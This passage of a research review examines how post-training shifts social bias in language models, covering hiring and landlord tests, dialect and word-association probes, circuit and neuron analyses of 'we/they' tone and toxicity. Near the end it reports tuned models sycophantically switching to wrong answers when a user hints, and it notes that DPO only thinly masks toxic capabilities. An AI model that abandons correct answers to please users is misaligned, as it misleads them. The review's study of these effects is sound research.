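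Even a small penalty can accumulate across applications if many employers use similar models that share it. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The share of excluded applicants rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the tuned ones, mainly because the tuned models agreed more about qualifications. But the tuned models also excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% of younger ones, which is conditional exclusion without any hostile language.

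### Changes across generations of chatbots

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 tuned models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. The applicants came in pairs whose profiles were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, invited applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names or men. Nine of them favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most of those tested on gender favored women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

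Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the prejudices in the training text and later brought models closer to neutral. The sequence fits OpenAI's models, but the study includes only one early model, and without base models it can't show that post-training caused the reversal.

Some differences in hiring tests are not preferences between groups. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models rated résumés with a racially distinctive name, whether Black, Hispanic or White, lower than résumés with no name. Other models rated the named résumés higher.

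### Ingroup favoritism, a developer's norm or overcorrection

The results mostly contradict the idea that post-training makes models loyal to their developer's country. If it did, American models should favor the United States against any opponent, and Mistral should favor France in every language. But the three Western models in Bladon and Bent's study were least unfavorable to China when its opponent was the United States. Mistral disfavored France in English, and the American models that Guey and colleagues tested were close to neutral on average. Qwen fits the prediction much better, but its preference for China was far stronger against the United States and its allies than against Indonesia or Venezuela. This could reflect a political outlook in its training data as easily as loyalty to China.

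The country prompts also don't assign the model a side, unlike experiments in which models divide points between arbitrary groups. Ingroup favoritism is an even less plausible explanation for hiring choices, because a model has no gender, race or disability. At most, it could have learned its raters' favoritism.

If the preferences instead come from a norm in the developer's training data, companies in the same country could produce models with different preferences, and a group's treatment would depend on how the training examples discuss it. The four Chinese companies' models do differ. Wang and colleagues also examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3. Disability came up somewhat less often than gender or race, and content supporting equal standing was 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This could explain why tuned models didn't come to favor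 disabled applicants, but the evidence is a correlation across three groups in one dataset. A reward model with similar leanings, such as the one that favored "woman" over "man" after training on Reddit votes, could have the same effect.

Such a norm need not be deliberate. It seems unlikely that any developer wanted to penalize applicants over 40, yet the penalty doubled in Olmo during instruction tuning. Training for other goals, such as choosing well-qualified applicants, may have changed how the model treats age. Bladon and Bent likewise can't distinguish an intended national preference from an accidental one.

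If tuning overcorrects, the base model should disfavor a group and the tuned model should favor it. Gao and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but the matched pairs rarely do. The base models in Wang and colleagues' study already slightly favored women and Black applicants, so there was no prejudice against them to overcorrect. In Gemma 3 and Granite 4, tuning brought the racial gap close to zero without a large overshoot.

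The best example of a reversal comes from *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026), in which people and models rated how likely they would be, as landlords, to invite various applicants to view a home. On a five-point scale, people rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than men who were not transgender. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model showed a similar gap (−0.18 for trans women and −0.21 for trans men), but its tuned version rated both groups 0.05 points higher than men who were not transgender. The researchers suspect that words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable answers that models learn in post-training. The other four pairs of base and tuned models don't show such a clear reversal. Mistral's base model already favored trans applicants, by 0.17 points for women and 0.09 for men, and tuning reduced both figures.

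## Direct questions compared with indirect associations

Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger answers that a model learned in post-training. If so, the model may respond differently when a prompt refers to a group only indirectly. To check, researchers compare *direct* tests, in which they ask a model whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement, with *indirect* tests, in which they have it pair words, fill in a blank, or judge a speaker whose dialect suggests a group. Many papers call the two kinds of bias explicit and implicit. In two prominent before-and-after comparisons, post-training improved the direct results, while the indirect results stayed about the same in one and became much worse in the other.

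### Pairing words

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, turned the Implicit Association Test into a written task. One prompt lists words about work and family in random order, such as "management" and "wedding", and the model writes either a man's or a woman's name after each, for example Ben or Julia. As Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, the score for this version is

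(share of work words paired with the man) + (share of family words paired with the woman) − 1.

Scores range from −1 for a fully reversed answer to 1 for a fully stereotyped one. If a model assigns Ben three of seven work words and Julia five of seven family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.14. A model that writes "Ben" after every word scores 0, so a general preference for one name cancels out.

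Bai and colleagues tested models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models showed significant bias in the expected direction on 15 of them, although they appeared unbiased on standard direct tests. The word pairs also predicted the models' choices in related decisions. All of the models had already been through post-training, so the study shows a gap between the two kinds of test but not whether post-training caused it.

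### Judging a speaker by dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed a technique from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. Their written version used 2,019 tweets in African American English, along with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt about what "a person who says" it tends to be like, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". For each adjective they averaged

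log [ P(adjective | dialect version) / P(adjective | standard version) ]

over the pairs of texts. A positive average means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect.

Although the prompts never mentioned race, the adjectives that the twelve models linked most strongly with the dialect were more negative than those Americans had chosen for African Americans in any survey since the 1930s. But when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the strongest associations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models with preference tuning, were all positive.

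The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted dialect speakers 68.7% of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1% of the time. They also matched dialect speakers with less prestigious jobs.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what preference tuning had changed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favorability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For dialect speakers, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which isn't a significant difference. The gap between the two tests grew because the direct answers became more favorable. Hofmann and colleagues also warn that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the increase they measured could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3). OpenAI also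 built GPT-3.5 on a newer base model, so the two models aren't a strictly matched pair.

The researchers think this happens because common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Their explanation fits the finding in *Aligning to What?* that a tuned Mistral model's dialect associations were mostly unchanged.

Dialect bias persists in newer chat models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three tuned models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, rated two versions of the same tweets, one of them in dialect, on 12 traits. The dialect versions got worse ratings on nearly every trait. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for articulateness, but under 0.2 for determination. When the models saw both versions side by side, DeepSeek's gaps grew by about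 52% on average.

Labeling the dialects in these side-by-side comparisons widened the gaps further in DeepSeek and in a small OpenAI model. The models that Hofmann and colleagues tested gave more favorable answers when the prompt named a group of people. These results may not conflict, because Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about the tweet. A model that calls a tweet inarticulate may be grading it against standard grammar, which is a different fault from judging its author negatively. Lower ratings for politeness and intelligence are harder to explain this way.

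Unfamiliar wording could also explain part of the dialect effect. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) had ten open models, some base and some tuned, judge speakers as tenants, neighbors and roommates. Compared with standard English, African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable on average, and Nigerian Pidgin made them about 13% more probable. These effects were only modestly larger than the effect of a trivial change, such as saying that a person likes blue instead of red. Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more probable for a roommate, which doesn't fit a coherent stereotype. However, Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted African American English better but had stronger stereotypes about its speakers, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

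### One model before and after post-training

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave both direct and indirect tests to a matched pair of models, the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Their 9,232 prompts combined "black" and "white" with three sets of opposites: weapons and harmless objects, guilt and innocence, and negative and positive adjectives.

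In the indirect version, the model received two words, such as "grenade" and "walkman", and had to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. In the direct version, it rated how much it agreed with a statement, for example that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". The researchers kept the two versions as similar in length and wording as they could.

| Test | Score without bias | Base model | Tuned model |
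|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: agrees with the stereotype | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect: pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

An unbiased model would score differently on direct questions and indirect association tests. It can reject every statement when asked directly, but an association test requires it to pair the words, so it would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

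These figures may overstate how much tuning strengthened the association. As in the hiring tests, the base model may have answered erratically, which would pull its indirect score toward 50%. Its direct score is also doubtful, because a model that agreed and disagreed arbitrarily could score close to 50% too.

When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names typical of Black and White men, such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model's indirect score fell to 38.5%. At face value, this means the model gave the negative words to White men more often than to Black men, but the scoring counts any response without the stereotype as unbiased, so refusals or unusable answers could also have lowered the score. When the prompt told the model to treat "black" and "white" purely as colors, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without that instruction.

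### Race or color

Sun and colleagues conclude that the tuned model treats "black" and "white" as colors when the context is ambiguous. Its training against racist answers then has no effect, because the model doesn't treat anything in the prompt as referring to race.

They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters by *activation patching*, which means copying the numbers that a network computes for a word in one prompt into another prompt. They took the numbers for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts and inserted them into a question that asks whether a blank refers to race or color. From the answers they calculated

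race-blind score = (change in the probability of "color") − (change in the probability of "race"),

averaged over the layers of the network, the successive stages in which it processes text. A positive score means that the copied numbers lean toward color.

| Words in the pairing prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", purely as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
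| Names typical of Black and White men | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the tuned model, the ambiguous words look like colors and quite unlike names. The researchers take the base model's scores near zero to mean that it keeps both meanings available. But the base model's score hardly changed even for names such as DeShawn, or when the prompt specified colors. If the method can't distinguish the two meanings where they are obvious, its result for the ambiguous words is weak evidence, and the claim that tuning made the model less aware of race loses much of its support.

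A second method had the 70-billion-parameter models describe their own internal numbers in words. On the indirect prompts, the tuned model produced 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model, which supports the researchers' account. But it also produced 60% fewer on the direct prompts, where it showed little bias. A model with fewer signs of race inside its network therefore doesn't always give more biased answers.

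In the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, replacing the internal numbers for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the indirect score from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacement worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Training the model instead on 431 examples that treat the words as racial terms lowered the score to 42.4%. Some of those examples also discuss discrimination, so the training may have taught general caution about racism along with the words' racial meaning.

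These interventions are good evidence that a racial reading lowers the score, but weaker evidence about the gap in the larger model. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model, so it mostly lacked the contrast between direct and indirect results that the researchers wanted to explain.

A more basic objection is that the model may be reading "black" and "white" as colors rather than races. English has long used black for evil and death and white for innocence, so a model could pair "black" with "guilty" without any racial association. If so, telling the model to think of colors should change the results little and using names instead should change them a lot, and both happened.

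Sun and colleagues answer that an association counts as biased if people could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the intention behind it. That is a reasonable standard for judging what users will see. But the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% after tuning could reflect a stronger tendency to read the words as colors rather than worse racial prejudice. The score after the intervention, 71.2%, is still well above 50%, which could mean that a racial stereotype remained or that some of the color meaning did. Dialect is better evidence for hidden racial stereotypes because it has no such second meaning, and preference tuning left the stereotypes measured with dialect roughly unchanged.

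### When the direct test shows more bias

If tuning only taught models to avoid obvious prejudice, direct tests should consistently show less bias than indirect ones. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent chat models and no base models. They report this pattern in *Redirected, Not Removed*, but their own figures fit it badly. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells security tools for AI models and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses.

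The study used seven tasks about nine kinds of group, including race, religion and caste. Its stereotype score is the share of usable answers that match the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral. The table shows averages for two direct tasks and four indirect ones.

| Model | Direct tasks | Indirect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 |
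| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Four of the seven models were more stereotyped on the direct tasks. The most direct task asked which of two people should get a role or privilege, such as a seat with the village elders at a feast. Models chose the stereotyped option in 98% of the scored answers. The average refusal rate was only 16.1%, although Kumar and colleagues say that models suppress bias on this task by refusing. The 98% figure covers 4,774 answers, about 28% of what seven models would give to 2,478 prompts, and refusals can account for only part of the shortfall.

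The indirect tasks also produced different results from one another. Every model scored about 0.99 when filling in blanks, but between 0.15 and 0.38 when choosing how a story continues. The instructions for one indirect task were to assign people to roles based on "common societal perceptions". A stereotyped answer there shows that a model knows the stereotype, so it would be odd to count it as a hidden preference.

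The clearest result is that models refused prompts with negative descriptions more often than those with positive ones. In the blank-filling task, they refused 8.7% of prompts with negative descriptions related to caste, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with positive descriptions, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the expected group for both kinds of description. Refusals can lower a bias score without changing the remaining answers. The models were more willing to link Brahmins, a high-ranking caste, with purity than to link Chamars, a low-ranking one, with pollution, though both answers express the same hierarchy. Base models seldom refuse, so the difference in refusal rates probably comes from post-training.

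Weeber and colleagues also found that results depended on the task. Their tuned models often favored marginalized groups in hypothetical decisions but gave stereotyped answers to BBQ questions that didn't provide enough information to answer. Tuning lowered the overall BBQ bias score from 12.0 to 4.3 in Qwen 3 8B but raised it from 2.2 to 11.9 in Mistral 7B and from 2.3 to 8.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. The low starting scores may again reflect erratic answers from the base models.

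Even within one model, the change depended on the group. In Llama 3.1 70B, tuning lowered the score for gender identity from 2.6 to 1.4 but raised the score for age from 23.7 to 32.1. The increase for age resembles the hiring tests, where post-training often increased the penalty for older applicants.

### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones tested whether this changes the results of Bai and colleagues' word-pairing task. They chose fifteen stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study and tested each 50 times per model and setting.

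| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude comparison is the cleanest evidence of an effect, because the researchers turned reasoning on and off in the same model. The first row compares two different OpenAI models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of that drop. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers instructed it to think step by step. Reasoning doesn't help every model. It didn't help Gemini, nor did it help Grok 4.1 in Kumar and colleagues' figures, where the reasoning version had a slightly higher indirect score.

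Apsel and Jones then repeated the task with words that people rate as neutral but that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't weaken word associations in general. More likely, it lets the model apply what it learned in post-training about prejudice, either while working out the answer or by correcting a stereotyped first attempt.

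Ambiguity also seems to matter. Reasoning lowered bias most for the stereotype linking race with guilt. It barely changed bias for words such as "dark" and "light" for skin or "fat" and "thin" for weight, which often describe things other than people. This fits Sun and colleagues' idea that a model has to recognize a social group before its training against prejudice has an effect. It also fits the objection that some of the remaining bias isn't about people.

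The result suggests that reasoning suppresses Claude's stereotyped associations rather than removing them. The model has the same parameters in both settings, and the stereotyped pairings return when reasoning is off. Still, a model that always reasons first may give users fairer answers than older indirect tests would suggest.

### Stereotypes and favoritism

A stereotype links a group with a trait, but that alone isn't favoritism. A model can associate women with family and men with careers without rating either group higher as people. Favoritism can also occur without a stereotype, as it did in Tajfel's experiments, where the groups were too new for anyone to have stereotypes about them.

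Ingroup favoritism also depends on who is speaking. The same football club is "we" to one fan and "they" to another, so a biased description should reverse when the speaker changes sides. The link between "black" and "grenade" doesn't place the model in a group, and it may stay the same whoever the model is speaking as.

Stereotypes can supply reasons for treating people worse. A model that is more likely to convict defendants who write in African American English produces conditional exclusion, whether or not it has an ingroup. A word association that isn't tied to a decision is much weaker evidence of unfair treatment. Psychologists have a similar dispute about the Implicit Association Test in people. Some think it measures hidden personal attitudes, while others think it mainly measures associations people absorb from their surroundings. The second view fits language models better because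 they learn associations from text.

Models score differently on direct and indirect stereotype tests, so they plausibly also do so on direct and indirect tests of favoritism, but the stereotype results don't demonstrate this. The "We are" and "They are" test that Hu and colleagues used is fairly indirect, because it never asks for an opinion about a group. Hostility on that test fell in some tuned models even when the prompt stayed the same, so post-training can affect more than answers to obvious questions about prejudice. A closer comparison of direct and indirect favoritism would assign a model to one of two invented teams, ask it directly which team is better, and then have it pair the team names with good and bad words.

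## What changes inside the network

A model can stop writing hostile sentences even if the parts of the network that produced them are intact. To find out whether those parts survive tuning, some researchers have examined the numbers a network computes as it processes a prompt. They have studied toxic language most closely. The work on "we" and "they" is newer and does not cover any model post-trained by a commercial developer.

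### Tracing "we" and "they" through a network

Each layer of a language model has *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and a *feed-forward block*, which transforms the information at each word separately. These components take their input from a shared list of numbers and add their output to it, so what one component adds can affect every later one. An *edge* is a connection from one component to a later one. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 158 components, counting its input and output, and 32,491 edges.

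In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, published in October 2026, Prama and colleagues searched for the edges that affect the tone of sentences about "we" and "they". They examined the base models GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their 660 prompts combined 165 identities with four sentence forms. A typical prompt is "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and its outgroup version has "They" instead of "We".

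To measure tone, they used a list that rates 10,219 English words for happiness from 1 to 9. They counted words above 6 as positive and words below 4 as negative. For each prompt they looked at the model's most likely next tokens and calculated

tone score = (total probability of positive words) − (total probability of negative words).

A model that gives positive words a probability of 35% and negative words 10% scores 0.25.

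The exact way to test an edge is activation patching: copying the numbers that travel along that edge from an altered prompt into a run on a normal one. The more the tone score changes, the more the edge matters. Repeating this for hundreds of thousands of edges would take too long, so the researchers used a shortcut called edge attribution patching:

edge score = | g · (a − a′) |

- a is the sending component's output on the normal prompt.
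- a′ is its output on the altered prompt.
- g is the gradient, which gives the change in the tone score for a tiny change in each number that the receiving component gets.

If a single number changes from 0.7 to 0.2 and its gradient is 0.4, the edge score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The method assumes the effect is proportional to the change, so it can misjudge edges where a large change has a disproportionate effect.

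The meaning of the score depends on how the researchers altered the prompt. In their main analysis, they replaced the identity with "abc" and kept the pronoun. A high score therefore means that a word like "liberals" affects the tone through that edge, first in sentences about "we" and then in sentences about "they". The researchers also tried swapping the pronouns, which tests the difference between "we" and "they" more directly, but small sets of edges usually reproduced the tone score less well than in the main analysis.

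The baseline scores are also puzzling because, in all four models, they are higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts (0.246 and 0.175 in Llama 2, for example). This would mean that the next words were more positive after "they". The expected gap appears when the models write 30 tokens (in Llama 2, the average scores are 0.228 for "we" and 0.119 for "they"). But the researchers ranked the edges by their effect on the next word, so it is uncertain whether these edges produce the gap in longer text.

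### A small share of edges with most of the score

A small share of edges accounted for most of the attribution score. In GPT-2 Small and Llama 3, removing the top 5% of edges eliminated at least 90% of the score. In Llama 2, the top 1% accounted for more than 70%. Most of the important edges were in the middle and later layers, with a peak around layers 8 and 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and around layer 20 of 32 in Llama 2.

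These percentages are the method's estimates, and the models' behavior changed much less. When the researchers patched the top 1% of edges, replacing their normal signals with those from the altered prompts, the bias score fell by 3% to 36%. The table compares this with patching the same number of randomly chosen active edges. It also shows how many of the 300 highest-scoring edges for "we" were also among the top 300 for "they".

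| Model | Top edges shared by "we" and "they" | Drop in bias, top 1% patched | Drop in bias, random edges patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 Large | 69% | 14.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 26.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 35.6% | 9.9% |

The top edges clearly matter more than the others, but patching them also ruined the models' general language ability. Llama 3's score on a test of choosing sensible continuations fell by 54%. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose by about 101,000. Guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 128,256, so the patched model was barely better than random.

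The researchers conclude that the pathways behind the bias are entangled with general language processing. Their control weakens this conclusion, because cutting random edges did about as much damage as cutting the edges related to bias. In Llama 3, the random cuts lowered the continuation score by 50% and raised perplexity by about 303,000. The experiment shows that cutting the bias-related edges would be a bad way to debias a model, but not that those edges are more important for language than other active edges.

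The falling overlap between "we" and "they" could mean that larger models handle praise of the ingroup and hostility to the outgroup more separately. This would fit Brewer's view that the two attitudes are distinct in people, and it could help explain why tuning sometimes lowers one and not the other. But the comparison covers only four models, which differ in much more than size. The researchers also seem to have counted edges differently in the two families. GPT-2 Large has 758 components and 810,703 edges, while each Llama model has 1,058 components but only 542,257 edges. These totals are what we would expect if the researchers counted three inputs per attention head in GPT-2 and one in Llama. Some of the drop in overlap between families may come from this difference, though overlap also fell within each family.

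Two random sets of 300 edges would share less than 1%, so chance can't explain even the 33% overlap in Llama 3. But the 67% that isn't shared could partly be noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated such searches with resampled data and different settings, and found that small changes often produced very different sets of edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing the prompts can have the same effect. A better baseline would be the overlap between the top edges found from two random halves of the "we" prompts. If those halves shared only 40% in Llama 3, a 33% overlap between "we" and "they" would be weak evidence of separate pathways.

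### The same edges after more training

The researchers then retrained the models in two ways and searched for the top edges again. One was ION, a debiasing procedure that combines instruction tuning with DPO. The other was training on the complete works of Shakespeare, a control unrelated to the bias prompts.

After debiasing, GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its top edges for "we" prompts, for "they" prompts and for the two combined. Llama 3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts, but 84% for the combined set. These results are not enough to conclude that debiasing suppressed the bias in GPT-2 Small and removed it in Llama 3.

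The Shakespeare results are evidence against that reading. Llama 2 kept only 2% of its "we" edges after training on the plays and poems, and GPT-2 Large kept only 10% of its "they" edges. If training on Shakespeare can replace nearly all the top edges, the same change after debiasing is not evidence that debiasing removed anything. Llama 3 kept about half of its edges after Shakespeare, so debiasing disrupted its "we" edges more than the control did, but this comparison is based on a single run of each kind.

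The 84% figure is also hard to interpret. In the original Llama 3, the same edge ranks first for both "we" and "they" prompts, with a score of about 6 for each. Yet it isn't among the top three in the combined set, where the highest score is 3.1. Perhaps effects in opposite directions canceled out when the researchers pooled the prompts. If so, the combined set can stay stable while the edges for one kind of prompt change completely.

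Neither kind of retraining resembles the long post-training of a commercial chatbot. Comparing Llama 3 with Meta's tuned version would have been more informative about the models people use.

### How DPO lowers toxicity

Research on toxic language asks more directly whether preference tuning deletes harmful components or bypasses them. Most of it concerns *neurons*, the small units that make up a feed-forward block. The output of a block is

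output = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the block's input, and each neuron i has two stored patterns, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The better the input matches the key, the larger the neuron's activation mᵢ, and the more of its value the neuron adds to the output. When the match is poor, the function f makes the activation almost zero. Some values make particular words more likely.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for neurons that make toxic words more likely in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal numbers, and it reached 94% accuracy. The classifier defines a *direction*, a pattern of numbers that is stronger when the text is toxic. They then picked the 128 neurons whose values were most similar to this direction. Several of these promote swear words, and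 others promote insults such as "idiots". One promotes "filthy", "feces" and "apes", the kind of vocabulary used to dehumanize people as animals.

The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. Average toxicity on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic neurons hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the old and new parameters, where 1 means the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the model. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons had together shifted the toxic neurons' input so that it matched their keys less well, which made them less active. The published version of Lee and colleagues' paper also covers Llama 2 7B.

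Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO works this way because of its penalty for moving away from the starting model. That is plausible, but the penalty applies to the probabilities of answers and so restrains the parameters only indirectly. A short training run with small steps might also leave most parameters nearly unchanged.

Later work found that bypassing the toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four base models and set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels. This produced only 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

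The rest came from slight shifts across the feed-forward neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the output away from the toxic direction, while the others moved it closer. The helpful shifts came from neurons whose values point toward toxicity becoming less active and neurons whose values point away from it becoming more active. When the researchers copied all the helpful shifts into the base models, toxicity fell about as much as it did after DPO, and more in GPT-2 and Mistral. The larger drops make sense because the researchers had left out the neurons that shifted the wrong way.

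Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked". Small, scattered changes fit suppression better than deletion, but their size alone doesn't show how easy they are to undo, which needs a separate test. The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction, which in these models corresponds mostly to swear words. When the researchers allowed several directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could count as toxic along one direction and as the opposite along another.

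Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, also lowered toxicity, by training models until a small classifier had trouble identifying toxic continuations from the models' internal representations. In GPT-2 Small, this erasure method made large changes in the later layers, mainly at the toxic words, while DPO made smaller changes across more words and layers. Both methods changed neurons related to toxicity more than neutral ones, but erasure changed the neurons most related to toxicity far more than DPO did.

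The models trained with DPO and erasure differed much less in their outputs than in their internals. On RealToxicityPrompts, Gemma 2B's average toxicity fell from 0.486 to 0.244 with DPO and to 0.215 with erasure, so the two models would look almost equally changed on an ordinary toxicity test. Toxic output can return after either kind of training, though usually more easily after DPO.

These findings may not apply to other forms of preference tuning. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three small instruction-tuned models. They measured how well a simple classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones using the models' internal numbers. In Llama and Qwen, DPO made them harder to tell apart. PPO, the algorithm that developers typically use for RLHF, changed little, and a method called KTO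 made them easier to tell apart. The effects also varied between model families. The study didn't measure toxicity or favoritism, but its results are a good reason not to assume that every chatbot has changed the way GPT-2 did under DPO.

### A tendency that grows after tuning

Post-training can also strengthen an influence that is weak in the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) examines misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. One cue is a user's remark that they believe the answer is C. Another is a false earlier answer that appears to come from the model. The researchers counted how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested.

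Base Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. The base versions of Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 also switched less than 4% as often as their tuned versions. Only Qwen 2.5 switched more before tuning than after, about 5,580 times compared with 3,680. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which might explain why the base model behaved like a tuned one.

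For each type of cue, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over the questions where it switched and subtracted the average for those where it didn't. The result is a direction associated with following the cue. In the tuned models, this direction predicted switches on new sets of questions fairly well. Given a random question where the model switched and another where it didn't, the direction ranked the first one higher 69% to 82% of the time on average, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers subtracted the direction as the model answered, they corrected 7% to 20% of the errors the cues had caused, compared with less than 5% for a random direction.

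Most base models switched too rarely for the same calculation. The researchers instead gave them the questions on which the tuned versions had or hadn't switched, and tested whether the base models' internal numbers could predict which group a question belonged to. Except in Qwen, adding the cue to the questions improved this prediction by only 1 to 9 percentage points. In the tuned models, the direction beat random directions by 20 to 31 points. The claim that tuning makes the direction three to five times stronger is based on this comparison.

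The ratio is rough because the researchers subtracted the effect of question difficulty for the base models but not for the tuned ones. A tuned model's internal numbers should also predict its own choices better than another model's numbers. Still, the difference in behavior is so large that tuning almost certainly increased cue-following in these four families.

In OLMo 2, the rate of switching rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after instruction tuning, and by then the directions already closely resembled those in the final model.

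None of the cues concerned social groups, so the study isn't evidence that post-training creates favoritism. But if tuned models also respond more strongly to being told which side they are on, they might favor that side more than their base models do. This new effect of the prompt could occur even if tuning had weakened the old gap between "we" and "they". The directions for different cues often had little in common, even when the behavior looked similar, so favoritism needs to be measured separately.

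### Why surviving parts and changed parts can both mislead

A tendency may disappear during tuning even if a component that once supported it survives. A model needs some internal representation of insults to recognize them, translate them or explain why they are offensive, and the neuron that promotes "filthy" and "apes" could be useful for all three tasks. A model with no tendency to insult people might have the same neuron because its training text contained the same vocabulary. Whether a model tends to produce insults depends on when the neuron becomes active and how later layers use its output.

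*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) shows that a set of edges can overlap heavily with a known one and still fail to reproduce the model's behavior. So the 98% overlap in GPT-2 Small's edges after debiasing doesn't rule out a change in how strongly those edges respond to "we" and "they".

A change in edges is equally weak evidence that favoritism was removed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five models a simple copying task with common words in some prompts and rare words in others. They extracted 75 sets of edges, which differed with how common the words were. But edges that seemed specific to rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the sets achieved at least 99% of the full sets' performance, and the different sets performed the same computation. Llama 3 could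 likewise have lost all its top "we" edges and still produce the same favoritism through other edges.

Internal signals can mislead even when their meaning seems obvious, as the signs of race did in Sun and colleagues' race-or-color analysis.

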